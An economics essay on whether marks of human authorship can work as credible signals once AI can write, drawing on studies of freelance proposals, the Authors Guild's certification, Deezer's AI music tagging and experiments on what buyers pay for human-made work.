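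The test for machine writing also has to be accurate. If f is the chance that a certifier wrongly punishes the author of a human essay, an honest writer will use the mark only if her profit, v − L, exceeds the expected penalty, fF, where L is the cost of her labour. Her profit is $50 here, so at a penalty of $10,000 she will give up the mark if f reaches 0.5%. The two conditions mean that p must be more than v/(v − L) times f, which is four times f in this example. Raising the penalty can't make up for a less accurate test, because it increases the expected loss of honest writers and liars in the same proportion. Someone writing in a second language may face a higher f, and so have more reason to avoid the mark.

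The certifier also has to be able to collect the penalty, and it can't collect from a liar who signs up under a false name and then abandons the account. It could ask for a deposit, but that would exclude honest writers who can't afford one.

An established writer has more at stake. If she sells 100 essays a year at a profit of $50 each, she makes $5,000. Using a chatbot for one essay would save her $150 of labour. With a 2% risk of exposure, she will stay honest if being caught would cost her more than $7,500, and losing the mark for two years would be enough. Spence studied job applicants partly because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and many people who write online are in the same position.

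### What happened to cover letters

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures what happened to one written signal once machines could produce it. The paper studies Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal, much like a cover letter. The sample covers about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business that employers receive around 60 applications within minutes, so any sign of an applicant's ability is valuable to them.

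Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, giving the most weight to how closely it responded to the particular job. In a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other. A proposal got no credit for being tailored to the job if the freelancer had copied almost all of it from an earlier application. The researchers also used the website's data to measure effort, as the time between a freelancer first opening the job post and applying.

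Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, freelancers took about a minute and a half on average to write a proposal. That effort was informative because the same freelancer wrote better proposals when she spent longer on them, and freelancers with better proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The highest-scoring proposals were nearly four times as likely as the average one to win the job.

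In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes proposals. The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the period after 26 March 2024, when employers had had time to adjust. The second row shows the price cut that would have helped a freelancer as much as raising the proposal's score by one standard deviation.

| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the website's tool) |
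| Value of a better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Do higher scores predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |
| Does more effort predict a five-star job? | Yes | Yes |

Proposals' scores became more varied, but employers paid less attention to the differences because they could no longer learn much from them. Effort still predicted good work, but employers can't see how long a freelancer spends on a proposal. Among freelancers who used the website's tool, those who spent longer on a proposal got lower scores, perhaps because their own edits made the text less specific.

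Galdin and Silbert say that the signal collapsed, which fairly describes its power to predict good work, but employers still valued a better proposal at 58% of the earlier figure. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of AI on signalling, since the average number of applications per job more than doubled and AI may have changed the jobs themselves. Language models have improved a lot since the study period ended, so employers may learn even less from proposals now.

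The researchers estimated the effect of losing the signal alone by building a model of the market before ChatGPT and removing written proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers gained by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for hiring less able people. The people who lost most were able freelancers who could no longer prove their ability, much like the owners of good cars in Akerlof's market.

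Other studies suggest that individuals can gain from AI while the signal gets weaker. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the tool on the same website made cover letters more tailored and raised applicants' chances of hearing back from an employer. Weaker writers' letters improved the most, and this is the kind of help that weakens a signal most in Spence's model.

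*Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most, but the improvements didn't lead to more interviews because they were mainly in standardised sections that matter less. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good human-written letters more. The spread of AI can therefore make human writing more valuable, which also gives people more reason to pass off AI writing as their own.

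According to Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make differences in skill clearer under some conditions. If skilled applicants get more out of AI tools than others, a good application could still reveal their skill, but it wouldn't show that they had written it without AI.

### Which marks can last

The two cost conditions give different answers for different kinds of content.

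| Content | What a liar risks | Can a mark separate honest senders from liars? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs and recordings from secure devices | The cost of breaking a device | Yes, if revocation comes before he breaks even |
| One photograph with very high stakes | The same cost, for a much larger gain | Not with a signature alone |
| Text by someone with a valuable reputation | Future income | Yes, if exposure is likely enough and false accusations are rare |
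| Text by an unknown or anonymous author | Very little | No |
| Text written under supervision | Getting caught on the spot | Yes, but somebody has to watch each writer |

The table's first row describes how cameras could work. For now, slow revocation and lax validation give forgers too much time, and photographing a screen takes little effort. These faults are easier to fix than the problem with text, because better hardware can't make it harder to produce an essay with a chatbot.

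An unknown writer can still rely on a magazine's reputation, as an unknown eyewitness can rely on a newspaper's. The magazine could lose subscribers if it wrongly vouches for her, so it has a reason to ask for her drafts and question her about them. Akerlof's brand names work the same way. A magazine that publishes hundreds of writers can also afford checks that none of them could pay for alone.

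## How human authorship is certified and what buyers pay for it

The Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, certifies books as human-written without reading them, whereas a magazine can ask an unknown writer for her drafts before vouching for her. The Guild launched its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025 and has since let other authors and publishers use it, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026).

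The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* reserves the mark for books whose text was written by people, except for a trifling amount. An author may accept corrections from a spelling and grammar checker but may not have AI rewrite whole sentences. She may use AI for brainstorming only at a very general level. If it develops her plot or characters, the book falls outside the spirit of the scheme, even if none of the AI's words appear in it. A translation needs its own certificate, so a novelist who writes in Ukrainian and has Claude translate her book couldn't certify the English text. If the Guild has certified her original, the English edition can still carry the mark, but it should make clear that the mark covers only the original.

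The Guild doesn't vet books because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. Instead, it verifies each author's identity and has her sign a licence agreement promising that the book qualifies. Members pay nothing and other authors pay $10 a title. An author who lies breaches the licence, infringes the Guild's trademark and may have to pay significant damages. The Guild compares this to an ordinary publishing contract, in which the author promises that the work is original and the publisher takes her word for it. (A publisher has at least read the manuscript, though.)

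### Whether the penalty deters anyone

Suppose the mark adds $100 to what a machine-written romance earns, and a court would award the Guild $50,000 in damages. Cheating then stops paying once the chance of being caught and successfully sued exceeds one in 500. Even that small chance may be hard to reach, because the Guild says enforcement can easily cost six figures. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reports that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026. Even if each title had brought in $10, the fees would total only $50,000, so the Guild could afford very few lawsuits.

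Limiting how many titles an author can certify may work better. The Authors Guild allows each author ten a year unless she gets special permission. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a writer known as Coral Hart who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a single year. Even with a verified identity, she could have certified only about one in 20 of them under the Guild's limit.

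The Guild could also do more checking than it does. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran 14,419 self-published novels through Pangram, a commercial detector with a reported false-positive rate of 0.04%. That rate is still too high for proving that a book contains no AI text. If the detector examined 300 passages of a human novel and made independent errors at that rate, it would wrongly flag at least one passage in 11% of such novels. The Guild could instead spot-check for books with more than a quarter of their passages flagged. It would hardly ever accuse an honest author this way, but it would miss cheats who had disguised the AI's writing.

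Books By People, a British start-up, certifies publishers instead of authors. It combines human evaluation, text analysis and a review of the editorial process, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). Its "Organic Literature" stamp allows AI for auxiliary tasks such as formatting or brainstorming. Geek Native's *Can an Organic Literature stamp save human authors from the AI flood* reports that the company planned annual spot checks and fees based on the number of titles. Books By People says readers can look up a certified book through an ID and QR code.

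Book publishers, like magazines, have reputations to protect. In 2026 Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that AI had written much of it.

All these marks are still so rare that a reader can't infer anything from a missing one. The Guild has certified 5,000 books, or one for every 700 of the about 3.5 million self-published titles that Americans registered in 2025 alone.

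The best-known scheme in music labels AI-generated work rather than human work. The streaming service Deezer scans uploads with its own detector and tags fully AI-generated albums (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Human musicians don't have to pay or apply for anything. Deezer keeps the AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and it pays no royalties on streams it finds fraudulent.

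### Typing records and proof of personhood

Some writing programs record and timestamp every keystroke, deletion and paste, so that a teacher or editor can replay how an essay was written. The log makes it easy to catch a student who pasted in a chatbot's answer, and the teacher decides on the punishment. The writer pays little but has to let somebody see her false starts.

A cheat can still retype the answer, but at 40 words a minute an 80,000-word novel would take 33 hours. That would slow down somebody producing 200 novels a year, unless a program did the typing. The log is therefore only as trustworthy as the computer that records it, which the cheat usually owns.

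A personhood credential is a digital proof that a real person holds an account. An issuer checks each applicant, for instance by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris, and gives each person only one credential. With suitable cryptography, the holder can use it without revealing her name.

The credential can't show that its holder wrote what they post, since they could paste in a chatbot's essay or rent the credential to a spammer. It is more useful for limiting how much one person can publish and for enforcing penalties. If a platform bans someone for cheating, that person can't return under a new identity, so even an anonymous writer would have something to lose.

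### What people say and what they pay

In surveys, where they don't have to spend any money, most people say they value human work more. *Struggle Premium* (2026) found that 72.9% of respondents said they were willing to pay more for creative work by a person. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% of 9,000 people in eight countries wanted labels on AI music, and that 41% of the streaming users among them wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks.

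People also rate the same work lower when they believe a machine made it. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments that Justin Berg and two colleagues ran with about 27,000 people in 2023 and 2024. Participants rated creative writing an average of 6.2% lower when they learned that AI was involved. The researchers tried giving the AI human qualities and presenting the text as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the effect.

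*Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites similar findings for paintings and music. It notes that researchers explain them in much the same way: people value the effort behind a work, its connection to its maker, and the experience they attribute to a human mind.

It is less clear that people will pay for certified human authorship. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. They showed it to 654 Americans, telling half of them that ChatGPT had written it and letting the others believe Brown had. They interrupted the story halfway through and asked what each reader would give up to see the ending. Readers could offer part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of transcription work.

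The readers who knew about ChatGPT rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they offered almost as much money and work for the ending. The differences were 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and either could easily be due to chance. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Within that group, those with the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than the others, but they didn't offer clearly less money or work.

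A reader halfway through a story may want to know how it ends no matter who wrote it, so this experiment can't show whether she would have chosen to start it. The sums were also tiny, and nobody else could see what participants chose. Readers might pay more for a human-written book that they can display on a shelf or give to a friend.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) avoided the first problem in *Creative destruction* by asking people to choose between small computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals improved simple games by instructing an AI coding agent over three rounds. An AI also redesigned the same games by itself, with one attempt at each and no chance to test the result. Buyers then named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a redesigned game instead of the original.

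In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs' games. Professionals' games did better than the amateurs' but worse than the AI's, although the professionals had expected to beat the AI.

Telling buyers who had designed each game made almost no difference. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either. They later recalled who had designed a game correctly 93% of the time, so most had noticed the labels.

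This is strong evidence against a general preference for human work, but the "human" label in this experiment was weak because AI had written the code for those games too. Buyers were comparing games made by AI alone with games made by AI following a stranger's instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann are also unsure whether their result applies to music or books, where stars dominate the market.

Research on pictures is mixed. Lane, Pickard and Walker titled their 2025 paper on a laboratory experiment "No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production". In *Valuing AI Art* (2026), a plan for a larger auction of art prints and haiku mugs, the team nevertheless predicts lower bids when buyers know that AI made the picture or the poem. Researchers at Columbia Business School found that people valued art labelled as human more only when they saw it beside art labelled as AI-made.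 If that holds for shops, a human mark would be worth more in one that also labels its AI products. But Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers saw both labels and still didn't pay more for human work.

### What happened in real markets

Three markets show what buyers did after AI products arrived. The table's stock image shares are rough estimates from a study of one marketplace.

| Market | Do buyers see an AI label? | AI share of supply | AI share of demand |
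|---|---|---|---|
| Music on Deezer, 2026 | Yes | More than half of new tracks on peak days | 1–3% of streams |
| A stock image marketplace, after December 2022 | Yes | About 64% of new images | About 60% of sales |
| Self-published novels on Amazon, 2023–2026 | No | 20% of titles | 12% of sales |

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but few people listen to them. Up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If these tracks had 2% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music would be 0.3% of the total.

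That isn't a fair test of what listeners prefer, because Deezer doesn't recommend the tracks, and a new song by an unknown person might not get many listeners without recommendations either. Wendel also reports that nearly 57% of some 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a large library isn't much, but these new users may have thought they had avoided AI music entirely.

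Deezer has promised to add a setting by the end of 2026 that hides AI music from search results. The share of users who turn it on will be better evidence of demand for filtering than a survey in which 41% of respondents said they wanted to filter out such music.

In December 2022 a large stock image marketplace announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, estimates that this raised total sales by 82% but cut sales of images made without AI by 28%. For every 100 images the marketplace would otherwise have sold, it sold 182, of which 72 were made without AI. The number of active artists who didn't use AI fell by 29%, and those who remained moved into niches.

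The labels therefore didn't protect human artists. A designer who needs a picture of a handshake for a brochure has little reason to care who made it, and the brochure's readers won't care either.

Buyers of self-published novels had no labels to go by. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books with more than a quarter AI text sold less than their share of titles would suggest, but readers may simply have liked them less. These books are also catching up, with their share of sales rising from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

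Human authors seem to have lost income as well. Among books with no detected AI text, those released in 2025 earned less per book than those released in 2023 in seven of eight genres, measured over the same period around launch. Revenue per book rose by 35% in the eighth genre, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI text had reached that genre later than the others and was least common there. This pattern fits the idea that AI books took sales from human ones, but the genres also differ in other ways. So far the market hasn't collapsed like the one in Akerlof's model, since books with no detected AI text still accounted for about 60% of sales in 2026.

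### Whether AI developers pay more for human text

AI developers also have a reason to want human writing. Goldberg told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies train their models on what people make: "Those human outputs become the inputs." A model trained repeatedly on the output of other models tends to lose rare words and ideas. Since 2024, the company Created by Humans has offered authors a way to verify that their work is human and license it collectively to AI companies.

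Licence fees don't show that developers pay extra for human origin. A developer who licenses a novel is also paying for legal permission to use it and for a professionally edited text. Measuring the premium would require comparing the prices of similar texts with and without proof of human authorship, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

AI developers may pay only a small premium for certified human text. Nearly everything published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was written by humans, so its date is proof enough. A developer who buys newer text in bulk can also tolerate some AI-generated text. Suppose 200 texts in a collection of 1,000 are AI-generated, and a detector finds 190 of them without flagging any human ones. Only 10 of the remaining 810 are then AI-generated, which may be clean enough for training without a certificate for each text. Proof of origin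 should be worth more for material that developers can't find in old books, such as reports of recent events.

### Whether scarcity will raise the premium

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that AI will make human work more valuable. As machines make ordinary goods cheaper, people will have more money left for things that depend on who provides them. He compares this to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As people grew richer, they spent a larger share of their income on things other than food.

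Imas also has experimental evidence from bids for art prints. When bidders learned that a human-made print was the only copy instead of one of many, its value rose by 44%. For an AI-generated print, the increase was only 21%, apparently because people felt the AI could always make another. This suggests that buyers pay more for unique objects, but that doesn't help e-book authors, who sell unlimited identical copies.

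One critic, to whom Imas replied, objects that what rich people buy today is a poor guide to what everybody will buy in a richer future. The spending of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income couldn't have shown how an American on $40,000 would spend it today. The objection applies less to the print auctions, which measured what people want now.

Both sides may be right about different goods. For routine information, such as opening hours or how to reset a router, people want a correct answer and have no reason to pay for a human one. Expert advice is a harder case because customers can't easily judge it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports experiments on such markets in which human experts generally served human customers more efficiently than AI experts did, partly because customers trusted them more. Human experts who could delegate to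 an AI did better still, provided that customers could see whose interests the AI had been set to serve.

Evidence keeps its value however good imitations become, because a picture editor covering a flood has no use for even a perfect fake. Verified footage from an unattended traffic camera would serve her as well as a photographer's, so a mark of human authorship would add nothing.

People often value personal communication for the effort behind it. Imas notes that the head of Starbucks credited handwritten notes on cups, among other things, with persuading customers to stay longer. A letter of condolence matters because a friend took the time to write it, and a better letter from a chatbot can't replace that. But such letters are unlikely to be certified, since the recipient knows the sender and would be hurt to learn that a chatbot wrote it. Imas's other examples include nurses, teachers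 and therapists, whose clients can usually see that they are human.

Art and fiction fall in between. Readers who want another romance much like the last one may behave like buyers of stock images. A novelist's longtime readers are more likely to care whether she wrote her new book, but they can already rely on her reputation. The Guild's mark is most useful to readers who care about human authorship and are considering a writer they have never heard of. But that writer has the least reputation to lose by lying, and the Guild hasn't read her book.
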